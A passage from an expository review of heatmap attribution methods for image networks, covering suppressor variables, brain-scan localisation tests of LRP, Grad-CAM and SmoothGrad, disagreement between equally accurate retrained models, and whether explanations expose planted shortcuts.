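| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 0.63–0.86 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.86–0.99 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.08–0.22 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
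| Orbital gyrus, area | 0.23–0.35 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.99 |

Grad-CAM never placed the putamen among its top three regions, although the network predicted the putamen's brightness well. Its coarse grid is a likely cause, so the researchers also tried earlier layers with finer grids. Moving back one group of layers raised the rate for the pallidum from 0.71 to 0.90 but lowered it for the caudate from 0.84 to 0.08. A user who doesn't already know the correct region can't tell which layer to use.

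LRP's maps looked sharper than Grad-CAM's but had broad patterns far from the target, often on both sides of the brain. LRP did comparatively well on the ventricles and the brain stem, which contrast strongly with their surroundings, though false patterns appeared there too. It did worst on the two thickness targets. The correct regions for these targets are among the least clear-cut, but SmoothGrad's rate of 0.04 for the insular gyrus suggests that this is not the main reason for LRP's poor results.

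### Suppressor variables

The study's main text counts any score outside the target region as a mistake by the method, even though using a feature unrelated to the predicted quantity can help a network predict it.

Suppose that a network estimates age from how dark the lines around a person's eyes look. Wrinkles contribute an amount $w$ to the darkness and shadow contributes $s$, so the network sees $w + s$. The wall behind the person shows the shadow alone. The wall has nothing to do with age, but the network can use it to remove the effect of the lighting:

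$$f = 40 + 10(w + s) - 10s = 40 + 10w$$

If $w$ is 1.2 and $s$ is 0.5, the prediction is 40 + 17 − 5 = 52 years. With zero darkness as the baseline, integrated gradients attributes +17 years to the lines and −5 to the wall. The map is faithful, because removing the shadow from the wall alone would raise the prediction to 57. But someone who read the map as a list of visible signs of age would wrongly conclude that people in front of dark walls tend to be younger.

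The wall is a suppressor variable, a feature that improves a prediction without being related to the target. Attribution methods can score such a feature higher than features that are related. If the shadow were a fifth as strong on the wall as on the face, the network would need a weight of −50 on the wall to cancel it, and a gradient map would mark the wall five times as strongly as the face.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good model uses age to adjust the reading. They list gradients, integrated gradients, LRP, LIME and Shapley values among the methods that give scores to suppressors such as age, although for Shapley values this can depend on how the user defines a missing feature. They conclude that a high score is not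 evidence that a feature is related to the target.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. Most of the methods they tested on synthetic images failed to separate important features from suppressors. For linear models, a simple alternative is to calculate the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the example, the covariance for the wall is zero because the shadow has cancelled out of the prediction. But this method requires a set of images, and it describes the model's general behaviour instead of explaining one prediction.

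Their criterion is useful for people who want to learn about ageing or disease from a heatmap, but it is wrong for judging faithfulness, because the network's calculation involves the wall.

The corrected brain measurements have the same structure as this example. The target is a region's size minus the size that the rest of the brain would suggest, so the network has to estimate both. The blanking test showed that the rest of the brain alone is almost useless for predicting the target, but the network may still need it when the region is visible. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this in their supplement, but answer that suppressors are a technical detail and that medical heatmaps should prioritize regions directly related to the target. A doctor may want this, but it means that the study's measures do not test faithfulness alone.

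Some of LRP's false positives could therefore be regions the network does use. Its maps tend to mark the ventricles, and wide ventricles are a good sign of general shrinkage, which the network has to account for. SmoothGrad's low false-positive rates don't rule this out. If the network estimates general shrinkage from many thousands of points, each has only a tiny slope, and the researchers may have removed these points, because they discarded everything below the 99th percentile before scoring a map.

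At least part of the problem, however, comes from LRP itself. For the same caudate network, one set of LRP rules gave a false positive rate of 0.59 and another gave 0.29, though the network's use of the ventricles cannot have changed. Blanking out the ventricles and measuring the change in predicted caudate volume would show how much the network depends on them.

### Why the ranking reversed on photographs

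Siegel and colleagues ran the same methods on 7,769 ImageNet photographs, using outlines of the main object as the correct regions. The ranking reversed, with LRP and Grad-CAM achieving high relevance mass accuracy and SmoothGrad doing less well. The researchers conclude that LRP and Grad-CAM suit ordinary photographs but do not transfer to brain scans.

The comparison changed several things besides the type of image. The photograph network was two-dimensional and predicted classes, and the researchers kept only positive scores for photographs but used absolute values for scans. An object's outline is only a rough guide to what a classifier uses, which may include the background. The invented diseases were classes predicted from brain scans, and SmoothGrad did well on them while LRP and Grad-CAM did not, so the change from numbers to classes is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

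The proposed explanation for Grad-CAM's difficulty locating brain lesions is that it relies on late layers, which in a photograph classifier represent whole objects. A lesion may be only a few unusually bright points, so a late layer's coarse grid is poorly suited to locating it.

For LRP, they suggest three possible causes: some of its rules favour strong edges, some mishandle evidence that lowers the output, and extreme brightness values may inflate the scores. The treatment of opposing evidence matters most for regression. Suppose that the final neuron of a network receives +2 from the caudate, +5 from a neuron that responds to the ventricles, and −5 from another neuron that responds to them in the same way. The output is 2, and the ventricles have no effect on it. The scores depend on the rule:

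| LRP rule | Caudate | Ventricles |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest rule | 2 | 0 |
| Positive contributions only | 0.57 | 1.43 |
| Positive contributions weighted 2, negative weighted −1 | 1.14 | 0.86 |

All three rows add up to 2, but the positive-only rule gives most of the credit to a region that makes no difference. Sarpong and Commey note more generally that certain LRP rules can give a score to an input that doesn't affect the model's output. Letzgus and colleagues' face maps could have the same defect because they partly relied on the positive-only rule.

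Averaged over the eight targets, the false positive rate was 0.56 for the positive-only rules and 0.54 for the rules with weights of 2 and −1, so keeping some negative evidence made little difference. Switching only the first layer to a rule that ignores the brightness of each point lowered the averages to 0.42 and 0.36, and the rate fell for every target. This suggests that brightness contributes to the false positives. But input times gradient also multiplies by brightness, and it performed well. It is equivalent to using LRP's simplest rule throughout, which suggests that the fault lies in the special rules and not in the basic idea of LRP. Siegel and colleagues say that separating the causes will require systematic experiments.

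Independent evidence suggests that edges and brightness attract high scores. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on photographs of cats and dogs, some with a translucent watermark. They tested five methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP, and all five gave the watermarked area about twice the average score. The presence of a watermark in the test photograph explained 45 to 67% of the variation in that area's score, while whether the watermark had been informative or irrelevant during training explained only 2 to 3%.

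Clark and colleagues then reversed the brightness scale, so that dark pixels had the highest values. LRP with a rule close to the simplest one now gave the watermarked area a lower score than the same area without a watermark, while LRP with separate weights for positive and negative contributions still gave it a higher score. The first rule therefore seems to follow pixel values and the second to follow edges. The study used absolute scores and classifiers, so the size of the effect could differ for signed heatmaps that explain a predicted number.

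### The case for LRP on brain scans

LRP's developers had some involvement on both sides of this question. Siegel and colleagues thank two of them, Grégoire Montavon and Wojciech Samek, for discussions about implementing the method. They also used a software package by researchers close to the original project. They call for LRP rules designed for brain scans rather than rejecting the method.

An earlier study by Hofmann, Beyer and colleagues (2022), *Towards the interpretability of deep learning models for multi-modal neuroimaging*, supported LRP. Its co-authors included two of the method's developers, Samek and Sebastian Lapuschkin. The researchers applied LRP to networks that predicted the ages of 2,637 people between 18 and 82. According to Taylor and colleagues, Hofmann's team first checked the method on simulated ageing, where high scores did correspond to greater age, and then found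 the highest scores for real scans in and around the ventricles. Siegel and colleagues consider earlier tests of this kind too small or too dependent on artificial changes to the images. In their 2025 follow-up, Hofmann and colleagues defend their choice of LRP by saying that it needs little computation and captures both local and global interactions between features, but neither advantage protects against false positives.

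Researchers still use LRP to explain brain age models. In *Bias and generalizability of brain age prediction models*, published in March 2026, the lateral ventricles had the highest average LRP scores in every dataset. This may well be right, because ventricles widen with age. But LRP also tends to mark them when the target is elsewhere, so the maps alone are weak evidence. Higgs and colleagues ask users to justify the rule they choose for each layer. Testing the rules on a target with a known location would be a good way to do that.

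### Location is only part of the answer

The UK Biobank tests measured where the scores were, not their sign or size. Siegel and colleagues took absolute values because their correct regions did not specify a direction of effect. A map that showed the caudate lowering a prediction it had raised could still get a perfect score. SmoothGrad's scores do not add up to the prediction, so its success here does not mean it can show how many years a region contributed.

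The researchers also smoothed every map over four millimetres and kept only the top 1% of scores. SmoothGrad's maps are noisy and need this cleaning. The researchers chose the cut-off because it gave the best results in nearly all cases, but they report that the methods ranked the same when each had its own best cut-off. Most of the experiments used one network design, ResNet-50, and a second, DenseNet-121, gave the same pattern. They did not test transformers, a newer type of network. A University of Tübingen project, *Validating Explainable AI in Clinical Neuroimaging*, is due to extend this kind of test to more designs by the end of 2028.

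The photographs already suggest that SmoothGrad's good results may not carry over to other kinds of image. In *FedXCrop (2026)*, a study of crop disease classifiers, SmoothGrad partly failed the weight test. After the researchers randomised the weights in the classifier and the last block of features, SmoothGrad's maps of 40 leaf images still had a correlation of 0.81 with the original maps, compared with 0.37 for Grad-CAM. The researchers conclude that much of the map came from simple structure in the image. Some similarity is expected when the earlier layers are intact, but the result is still a reason to test SmoothGrad again before using it on a new kind of image.

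Synthetic images allow stricter tests. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience (2021)* describes a regression benchmark for climate maps and notes that such benchmarks are very rare for regression. The output is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, so the correct contribution of every pixel is known, including its sign. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth (2023)* also provides exact values for regression and classification. A benchmark in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods (2022)* tests the signs of attributions for a classifier, using circular frames that count for a class and square frames that count against it. *XAI-TRIS (2023)* places known shapes on different backgrounds to control the suppressors.

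These benchmarks have a weakness that the brain scans don't have. A trained network only approximates the function that generated the data, so a heatmap could differ from the correct answer because of the network rather than the method. Results on simple synthetic pictures may also not predict how a method behaves on real ones.

The UK Biobank approach could be adapted to photographs of faces. Researchers could measure mouth width, subtract the width predicted from the rest of the face, and train a network to predict the remainder. A good heatmap should mark mainly the mouth, though the same caution about suppressors applies. This would test heatmaps on the kind of image for which people want explanations of predicted age.

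## Do equally accurate models give the same explanation?

A network's initial weights and the order of its training pictures are random, so a second training run produces a different network. The second network may be just as accurate as the first, but its heatmap for the same photograph can look quite different.

The three-patch model shows how this can happen without a mistake anywhere. Suppose that in every training photograph the mouth is 8/15 as bright as the eyes, as it is in the example photograph (0.4 against 0.75). Then these two models return the same age for every training photograph:

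$$f_1 = 40 + 20a + 10b - 14c, \qquad f_2 = 40 + 47.5b - 14c$$

Both models predict 52 years for the example. Against a black baseline, the eyes, mouth and hair receive attributions of 15, 4 and −7 years in the first model and 0, 19 and −7 in the second. Both maps are faithful, because blackening the eyes lowers the first prediction by 15 years and leaves the second unchanged. The training data give no reason to prefer either model, and someone who sees only one map cannot tell that the other exists.

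The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, define a Rashomon set as all the models whose error $L$ is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best one:

$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon = \{\, f : L(f) \le L^* + \epsilon \,\}$$

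With a tolerance of 0.1, an age network would count as near-equal if its average error were within 0.1 years of the lowest. Apicella and colleagues trained classifiers 100 times in each of many settings. On one set of small photographs, accuracy typically varied by less than half a percentage point between runs. They found that the number of near-equal models was a poor indicator of how much those models disagreed in their predictions or heatmaps.

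### Six networks that predict how real an image looks

Re Depaolini and Hasson looked for the effect in image regression. They used a public set of AI-generated images that 25 people had rated for authenticity, or how natural the images looked. They removed images whose prompts asked for illustrations, art or imaginary scenes, which left 1,367. They put the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

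They froze six pretrained backbones so that training could not change the features. Five had been trained to classify labelled photographs. The sixth, Barlow Twins, had been trained without labels to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same image. On each backbone they trained a small regression head ten times, with new random weights and a new split of the images each time. Each head had between 0.5 and 1.2 million parameters but only about 950 training images, which meant that many different heads could fit the data.

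No model can match the ratings perfectly, because another 25 people would have given somewhat different averages. To estimate the limit, the researchers repeatedly split the raters into two groups and correlated the groups' averages. The correlation was 0.50, which implies a reliability of 2 × 0.50 / (1 + 0.50) = 0.67 for the full panel. The square root of this, 0.82, is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation with the ratings that we can expect from a model. The best backbones reached a correlation of about 0.63.

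| Backbone | Correlation with ratings | Typical error (points) | Grad-CAM agreement across retrainings | Overlap of top 5% of Grad-CAM map | LIME agreement across retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 7.10 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 7.48 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.56 | 8.52 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| VGG-16 | 0.54 | 8.62 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 8.82 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
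| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 9.85 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

The agreement columns give the average correlation between the ten heatmaps of the same picture. Overlap is the area in both maps' top 5% divided by the area in either map's top 5%. An overlap of 0.41 means the maps share roughly 58% of their brightest pixels, and 0.81 means they share about 90%. The ten versions of DenseNet161 made very similar predictions (average correlation 0.90) but often highlighted different places.

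Agreement between backbones was much weaker. The researchers averaged the ten maps from each backbone and correlated these averages. The correlations were low to moderate for Grad-CAM, where the maps from the two VGG networks differed noticeably from those of the other four, and low for LIME. For multiscale masking, the occlusion method that covers squares of three sizes, they were close to zero, except for 0.35 between the two VGG networks. These correlations are averages over pictures, and the backbones agreed well on some pictures.

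The masking result is harder to interpret than the others. Masking took so much computation that the researchers used a single network per backbone, so they could not average out differences between retrainings. They also did not measure how well masking maps agree across retrainings of the same backbone. If that agreement is low too, differences in architecture explain little of the near-zero correlations.

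The six networks also differed in accuracy. With a tolerance of half a point, the Rashomon set would contain only Barlow Twins and DenseNet161. Some of the disagreement between other pairs may arise because one network is less accurate.

### What a frozen backbone leaves untested

The correlations of 0.99 are weaker evidence of stability than they seem, because the design made high agreement likely. A Grad-CAM map is a weighted sum of the backbone's feature maps. The backbone was frozen, so all ten versions share the same feature maps and can differ only in the weights. Enlarging the coarse maps to the size of the picture also smooths them, which raises the correlation further. Re Depaolini and Hasson acknowledge that their test measures the stability of the regression head and not of the whole network.

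They also pruned each network before making the Grad-CAM maps, removing feature maps from its last convolutional layer as long as this reduced the error on the test images. Barlow Twins lost 28% of its feature maps, and the correlation between its predictions and the ratings of those images rose from 0.62 to 0.80. The researchers don't present this as a gain in accuracy, since the pruning used the test ratings. The heatmaps therefore explain slightly different networks from those whose accuracy is in the table.

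*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compared glaucoma classifiers of the same design trained on different portions of a set of eye photographs. For VGG-19, the median correlations between maps were mostly between 0 and 0.25, far below 0.99. The study covered seven attribution methods and its networks predicted a diagnosis, so frozen features may explain only part of the difference.

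Brain-age regression offers a closer comparison. In *Do pre-processing and augmentation help explainability?*, Cho and Wallraven trained a three-dimensional network from scratch with 100 random seeds in each of four setups. The scans were either aligned to a standard brain or unaligned, and training was done either with or without random flips and distortions. They compared networks once each had reached a set error. For the most accurate group, that error was 5.4 years with aligned scans and 6.1 years with unaligned ones.

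Networks trained on aligned scans mostly highlighted the ventricles and nearby structures deep in the brain, while those trained on unaligned scans mostly highlighted the occipital lobe, at the back. Networks trained with different seeds also highlighted more of the same locations when the scans were aligned, and random distortions during training increased this overlap a little more.

However, Cho and Wallraven used Guided Backpropagation, whose maps barely changed when the weight test randomized the weights, so it could exaggerate the agreement between seeds. Its maps also tend to follow edges, and alignment moves the edges, so the shift from the ventricles to the occipital lobe may partly reflect the change in the scans. The effect of random distortions is better evidence that training matters, because the test scans were the same in that comparison.

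### Consistent maps of the wrong quantity

The same 25 people had also rated the quality of each image, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.84. A network could therefore predict authenticity fairly well by detecting blur and other technical flaws. To check for this, Re Depaolini and Hasson calculated a partial correlation, which measures how closely the predictions follow authenticity after removing what both share with quality. If $A$ is rated authenticity, $\hat{A}$ the prediction and $Q$ rated quality,

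$$r_{A\hat{A}\mid Q} = \frac{r_{A\hat{A}} - r_{AQ}\,r_{\hat{A}Q}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AQ}^2)(1-r_{\hat{A}Q}^2)}}.$$

For VGG-16, the average correlations are 0.54 with authenticity and 0.61 with quality, so the numerator is 0.54 − 0.84 × 0.61, or only about 0.03. The table shows the averages over ten retrainings.

| Backbone | Correlation with authenticity | Correlation with quality | Partial correlation with authenticity |
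|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| VGG-19 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

The VGG networks were trained on authenticity ratings but predicted quality better, and their partial correlations did not differ significantly from zero. Yet their Grad-CAM maps were among the most consistent in the study, and VGG-16 had the highest overlap. A user who chose a network by the stability of its heatmaps could easily have chosen one that measured quality instead of authenticity. Checking for agreement between architectures would not have avoided this error, because the only backbones whose masking maps agreed moderately were the two VGG networks.

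EfficientNetB3 predicted the ratings less accurately than either VGG network, and its attribution maps varied more, but it captured some of what distinguishes authenticity from quality.

Even for Barlow Twins, a partial correlation of 0.24 means that the predictions account for only about 6% of the variation in authenticity that quality does not explain (0.24² ≈ 0.06). Most of the signal behind all six sets of heatmaps could therefore be quality, but there may have been little else to find. Given the reliability of the two ratings, 0.67 and 0.76, their correlation could not exceed about 0.71 if the rating errors were independent. It was actually 0.84, which suggests that a person who happened to like a picture rated it higher on both scales. The study gives a noise ceiling only for the ordinary correlation, not the partial one, so 0.24 may be closer to the limit than it looks.

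Anyone with ratings of a suspected proxy can run the check without a heatmap. For a model of apparent personality, the proxy might be how old or attractive the person looks. The check cannot detect a proxy that nobody thought to measure.

How well an image's maps agreed across retrainings was also only weakly correlated with the model's error on that image. The strongest correlation was −0.14 and none was significant, although the researchers had expected smaller errors where the maps agreed more. For Barlow Twins and EfficientNetB3, the maps did agree more on images that people found more authentic.

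### Unreliable methods or different networks?

*An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a heatmap depends on the network, the picture and the attribution method. When the same method produces different maps for two networks, it may have failed on one or both, or the networks may use different parts of the picture.

*Agree to Disagree* (2021) attributes the disagreement to the networks. In its experiments, networks of identical design learned different features when the random seed, the order of the training data or the dropout rate changed. Support vector machines did not have this problem because training one normally leads to a single best solution, so repeated runs give the same model and the same map. This shows that changes in the model produced the disagreement, but an attribution method could still describe each network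 inaccurately.

The authenticity study also has evidence, independent of the heatmaps, that the models really differ. The partial correlations separate the VGG networks from the rest. Averaging the predictions of all 60 networks also raised the correlation from 0.64 for Barlow Twins to 0.73. Averaging only retrainings of Barlow Twins could have raised it to just about 0.67, because their predictions were so similar. Most of the gain must therefore come from combining backbones that make different errors.

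Each score in a masking map is a measured change in the network's output, so these maps are also hard to dismiss as mistakes about the network. If covering a hand lowers one network's prediction and raises another's, the two networks do respond differently to the covered image. But the black square alone may cause that difference, and the networks may use the hand in the same way when it is visible.

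The attribution methods probably cause some of the disagreement too. In DenseNet161, the layer that Re Depaolini and Hasson used for Grad-CAM supplies only 48 of the 2,208 features that reach the regression head, so the Grad-CAM map leaves out most of what the head receives. LIME's linear models accounted for only 44 to 60% of the variation in the networks' outputs, depending on the backbone. They also did not run the weight test or similar checks on their own networks.

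LIME's maps also vary with its random seed. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes a way to separate this variation from the effect of retraining. The researchers reran the explanation method on a fixed model, then retrained the model while keeping the method's random seed fixed. Retraining generally caused more of the disagreement on two small sets of tabular data, while rerunning the explanation method did on two larger sets. The same procedure would work for LIME maps of images.

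Both readings are therefore partly right, but the available data don't show how much each contributes. Apicella and colleagues likewise caution that low agreement between maps doesn't prove that two models work differently.

How much this disagreement matters depends on the question. Someone who wants to know why a particular network gave their photograph a low score needs a faithful map of that network, and a different map from another network doesn't make it wrong. The disagreement matters more to a psychologist who wants to know what makes images look authentic to people. One of the networks may use the same cues as people, or each may use some of them, but the maps don't show which is the case. Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that such heatmaps are weak evidence about how people judge images.

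### Why brain-age maps agree more

Some studies of brain age report much better agreement between architectures. *Reproducibility of Brain Age Saliencies Across Deep Neural Network Architectures* (Kim, Imms and colleagues, 2023) compared two regression networks on scans of 5,851 people. Both networks relied more on the right lateral temporal lobe and superior frontal gyrus for men, and more on occipital regions for women. Their maps differed in detail but showed the same overall anatomical pattern.

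*Bias and generalizability of brain age prediction models* compares two networks with different designs and training data, whose average errors were 3.9 and 3.7 years. Averaged over four datasets, the right lateral ventricle had the highest LRP score in both networks. In the dataset with mostly older people, however, the cerebellum ranked first for one network and outside the top five for the other. The agreement on the ventricles is weaker evidence than it seems, because LRP tends to mark them even when the target is elsewhere.

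These results are averages over many people, whereas the authenticity study compared maps picture by picture. Averaging removes much of the noise in individual maps. Levakov, Rosenthal and colleagues (2020) therefore combined maps across people in *From a deep learning model back to the brain*, using an ensemble of networks trained to predict age from brain scans. They report that this made the maps substantially more replicable, and that the fluid-filled cavities contributed most to the predictions. Averaging works here because aligned scans have the same structure in the same place. It would also work for aligned faces, but not for assorted pictures of animals, streets and people. A group map also can't explain why one person received a particular prediction.

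### Explaining an average of 60 networks

Re Depaolini and Hasson responded to the disagreement by explaining the combined prediction. The average of all 60 networks had a typical error of 6.04 points, compared with 7.01 for the best single backbone. A version that learned a weight for each network had a similar error of 6.14 and a correlation of 0.71.

They then made masking maps for the averaged prediction. For any covered patch $P$, the change in the average is the average of the changes:

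$$\bar{f}(x) - \bar{f}(x_{\text{without } P}) = \frac{1}{60}\sum_{m=1}^{60}\big[f_m(x) - f_m(x_{\text{without } P})\big]$$

Before any rescaling, the ensemble's map is therefore the average of the 60 separate maps. For the two models at the start of this section, averaging would give the eyes 7.5 years, the mouth 11.5 and the hair −7. The average accurately describes the combined prediction, but it hides disagreement between the networks. A region that adds six points in half of the networks and subtracts six in the other half looks irrelevant. A second map, computed from the same 60 maps without further runs, could show how much the networks differ at each place.

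Even the first map takes hours per image, because it requires masking with all 60 networks. The researchers tried LIME as a faster substitute. Its linear models fitted the ensemble's predictions reasonably well, with an $R^2$ of 0.6 to 0.7, but its maps correlated with the masking maps at only 0.5 to 0.6. They concluded that LIME could not replace masking here. They used the masking maps as the standard, although they did not test either method's maps for faithfulness.

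## Can an explanation reveal that a model relies on a shortcut?

Re Depaolini and Hasson were able to discover that two of their networks predicted image quality better than authenticity only because they had quality ratings to check against. Nobody can run that check for a shortcut they haven't thought of, so developers often turn to heatmaps, encouraged by some famous cases. Clark and colleagues recount one in which LRP, when applied to a classifier of horses and cars, highlighted a photographer's watermark that turned out to be more common in one class than in the other.

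### Planted shortcuts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this use of heatmaps by planting shortcuts in X-rays of children's hands, X-rays of arthritic knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto every pre-puberty hand X-ray in the training set, so a network could recognise that group without using the bones. In other versions they added stripes or blurred the background.

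Adebayo and colleagues' results all concern classifiers. They sorted bone age, which is naturally a number, into five classes from infancy to post-puberty. They also treated the knee grades, which run from 0 to 4, as five separate classes.

To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added it to images that the network had not assigned to the matching class $j$, and counted how often the prediction switched to $j$:

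$$\text{score} = P\big(\text{class}(x + \text{shortcut}) = j \;\big|\; \text{class}(x) \ne j\big)$$

A network with a score above 0.85 counted as relying on the shortcut, and one with scores below 0.1 for every shortcut and class counted as normal. A regression model has no class to switch to. The natural counterpart is the average change in the prediction, in years for an age network:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x + \text{shortcut}) - f(x)\big]$$

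They then compared heatmaps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Three of their measures cover different situations:

- **Known shortcut:** how closely the shortcut network's map of a tagged image resembles an ideal map that marks only the tag. A high score is good.
- **Unknown shortcut:** how closely the two networks' maps agree on images without the tag. A high score is bad, because someone who inspects only untagged images would notice nothing wrong.
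- **False alarm:** how closely the two networks' maps agree on tagged images. A high score is bad, because the normal network then appears to rely on the tag as well.

The table gives the results for hand X-rays.

| Measure | Shortcut | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known shortcut | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
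| Unknown shortcut | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Unknown shortcut | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm | Blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The maps marked the tag when the network relied on it but mostly missed the blur, even though the researchers knew where to look.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag. Their scores support this less clearly, because 0.37 is only weak similarity on their scale, so the two networks' maps did differ. But two normal networks with different starting weights can also produce different maps. The study's tables don't compare two normal networks, so they can't show how much of the difference came from the shortcut. A user with no normal network for comparison would have even less evidence.

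### False alarms

The normal networks' maps also marked the tag. Adebayo and colleagues scored how closely each network's maps matched the ideal map for a network that relies on the tag. For the dog photographs, the normal network's gradient maps scored 0.76, and those of the network that did rely on the tag scored slightly lower, at 0.71.

Clark and colleagues found something similar with their cat and dog classifiers. Scores for a watermark were higher in networks trained without watermarks than in networks that had learned to use it.

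Some of these false alarms may be accurate. Adding a tag can change a normal network's output without changing the predicted class, and a faithful map should show this. In Clark and colleagues' study, the networks trained without watermarks separated cats from dogs slightly less well when half the test images had one (0.87, down from 0.90, where 1 is perfect), so the watermark did affect their outputs. With regression, every change in the output counts, so it makes more sense to measure how many years the tag adds to the prediction than to ask whether the network uses it at all.

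Methods that hide parts of the image may give fewer false alarms, because hiding a tag that has no effect leaves the output unchanged. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, planted tags, bright lines and dark obstructions in chest X-rays of people with enlarged hearts. They counted how many of the affected pixels were in the top 10% of each map. Approximate Shapley values did best among the methods that work on an ordinary network. They marked tags, which fit inside one superpixel, very well, but marked the lines poorly. Guided Backpropagation scored similarly whether or not the network relied on the shortcut. The researchers recommend Shapley values for checking a trained network, but their experiment measured only how well the maps marked shortcuts whose locations were known.

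### What 200 people concluded from the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to judge a dog breed classifier. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

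Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, and some saw only the predictions. Others saw concept scores, which measure how strongly a class responds to a concept that the user defines with example images, such as a hospital tag. The rest saw the training images that most influenced the prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
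|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Among people who received no warning, SmoothGrad lowered the median rating of the shortcut model to 3, compared with 4 for those who saw only predictions. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so most people did not reject the model. The median fell below 3 only for people who had both a warning and concept scores, and someone must already have thought of testing for the tag to produce a concept score for it.

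Medians on a five-point scale are coarse. Warned participants who saw only predictions rated the shortcut model above the normal one, which suggests that a one-point difference should not carry much weight. But *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reported a similar outcome. In its experiment, all birds appeared in front of sky and all dogs in front of a bamboo forest. The maps clearly marked the backgrounds, yet users did not convincingly reject the classifier.

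Adebayo and colleagues advise using heatmaps to confirm a suspected shortcut, by choosing images that contain the shortcut and explaining the class it predicts.

### Training a detector on the heatmaps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information about shortcuts than this suggests. They objected to the similarity scores because, on artificial heatmaps for a simple task, the scores barely separated ideal maps from pure noise. On the known-shortcut measure, ideal maps scored 1.000 and noise scored 0.965. On the unknown-shortcut measure, where lower is better, they scored 0.991 and 0.996. Adebayo and colleagues had found similarities close to zero between random images, so the scale seems to depend heavily on the images and settings.

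Cardozo and colleagues used a classifier instead of a person to judge whether heatmaps reveal a shortcut. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the classifier on heatmaps from 70 networks of each kind to predict, from a single heatmap, whether the network behind it used the shortcut. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on heatmaps from the other 60 networks, where guessing gives 0.5.

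The idea comes from information theory. If $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of maps from the two kinds of network, the lowest possible average loss for a detector, in bits, is

$$\ell = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P, Q),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Real detectors rarely get close enough to this limit for the loss to be a good estimate, so the researchers report accuracy.

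One study tested integrated gradients on two sets of simple computer-generated shapes. The table includes the accuracy for the hardest images, which lacked the shortcut and belonged to classes unconnected with it.

| Planted shortcut | Flat shapes, all images | Flat shapes, hardest images | 3D shapes, all images | 3D shapes, hardest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
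| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

These results are strong evidence that maps of ordinary images contain some trace of a shortcut. They also supply the comparison missing from the earlier study. The detector worked on unseen networks, so it can't have relied on random differences between individual training runs.

These results don't show that a person could find an unknown shortcut by looking at the maps. Cardozo and colleagues say that the maps of the hardest 3D images contain no obvious sign that people could use. Their detector can use the information in these maps only because it has learned from many networks already known to rely on the shortcut, so building it requires knowing the shortcut. Anyone who knows the shortcut can add it to some images and measure the change in the predictions, which takes much less computation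 than training 200 networks. The detector also gives only a yes or no, and it could be responding to some other effect of training on altered pictures.

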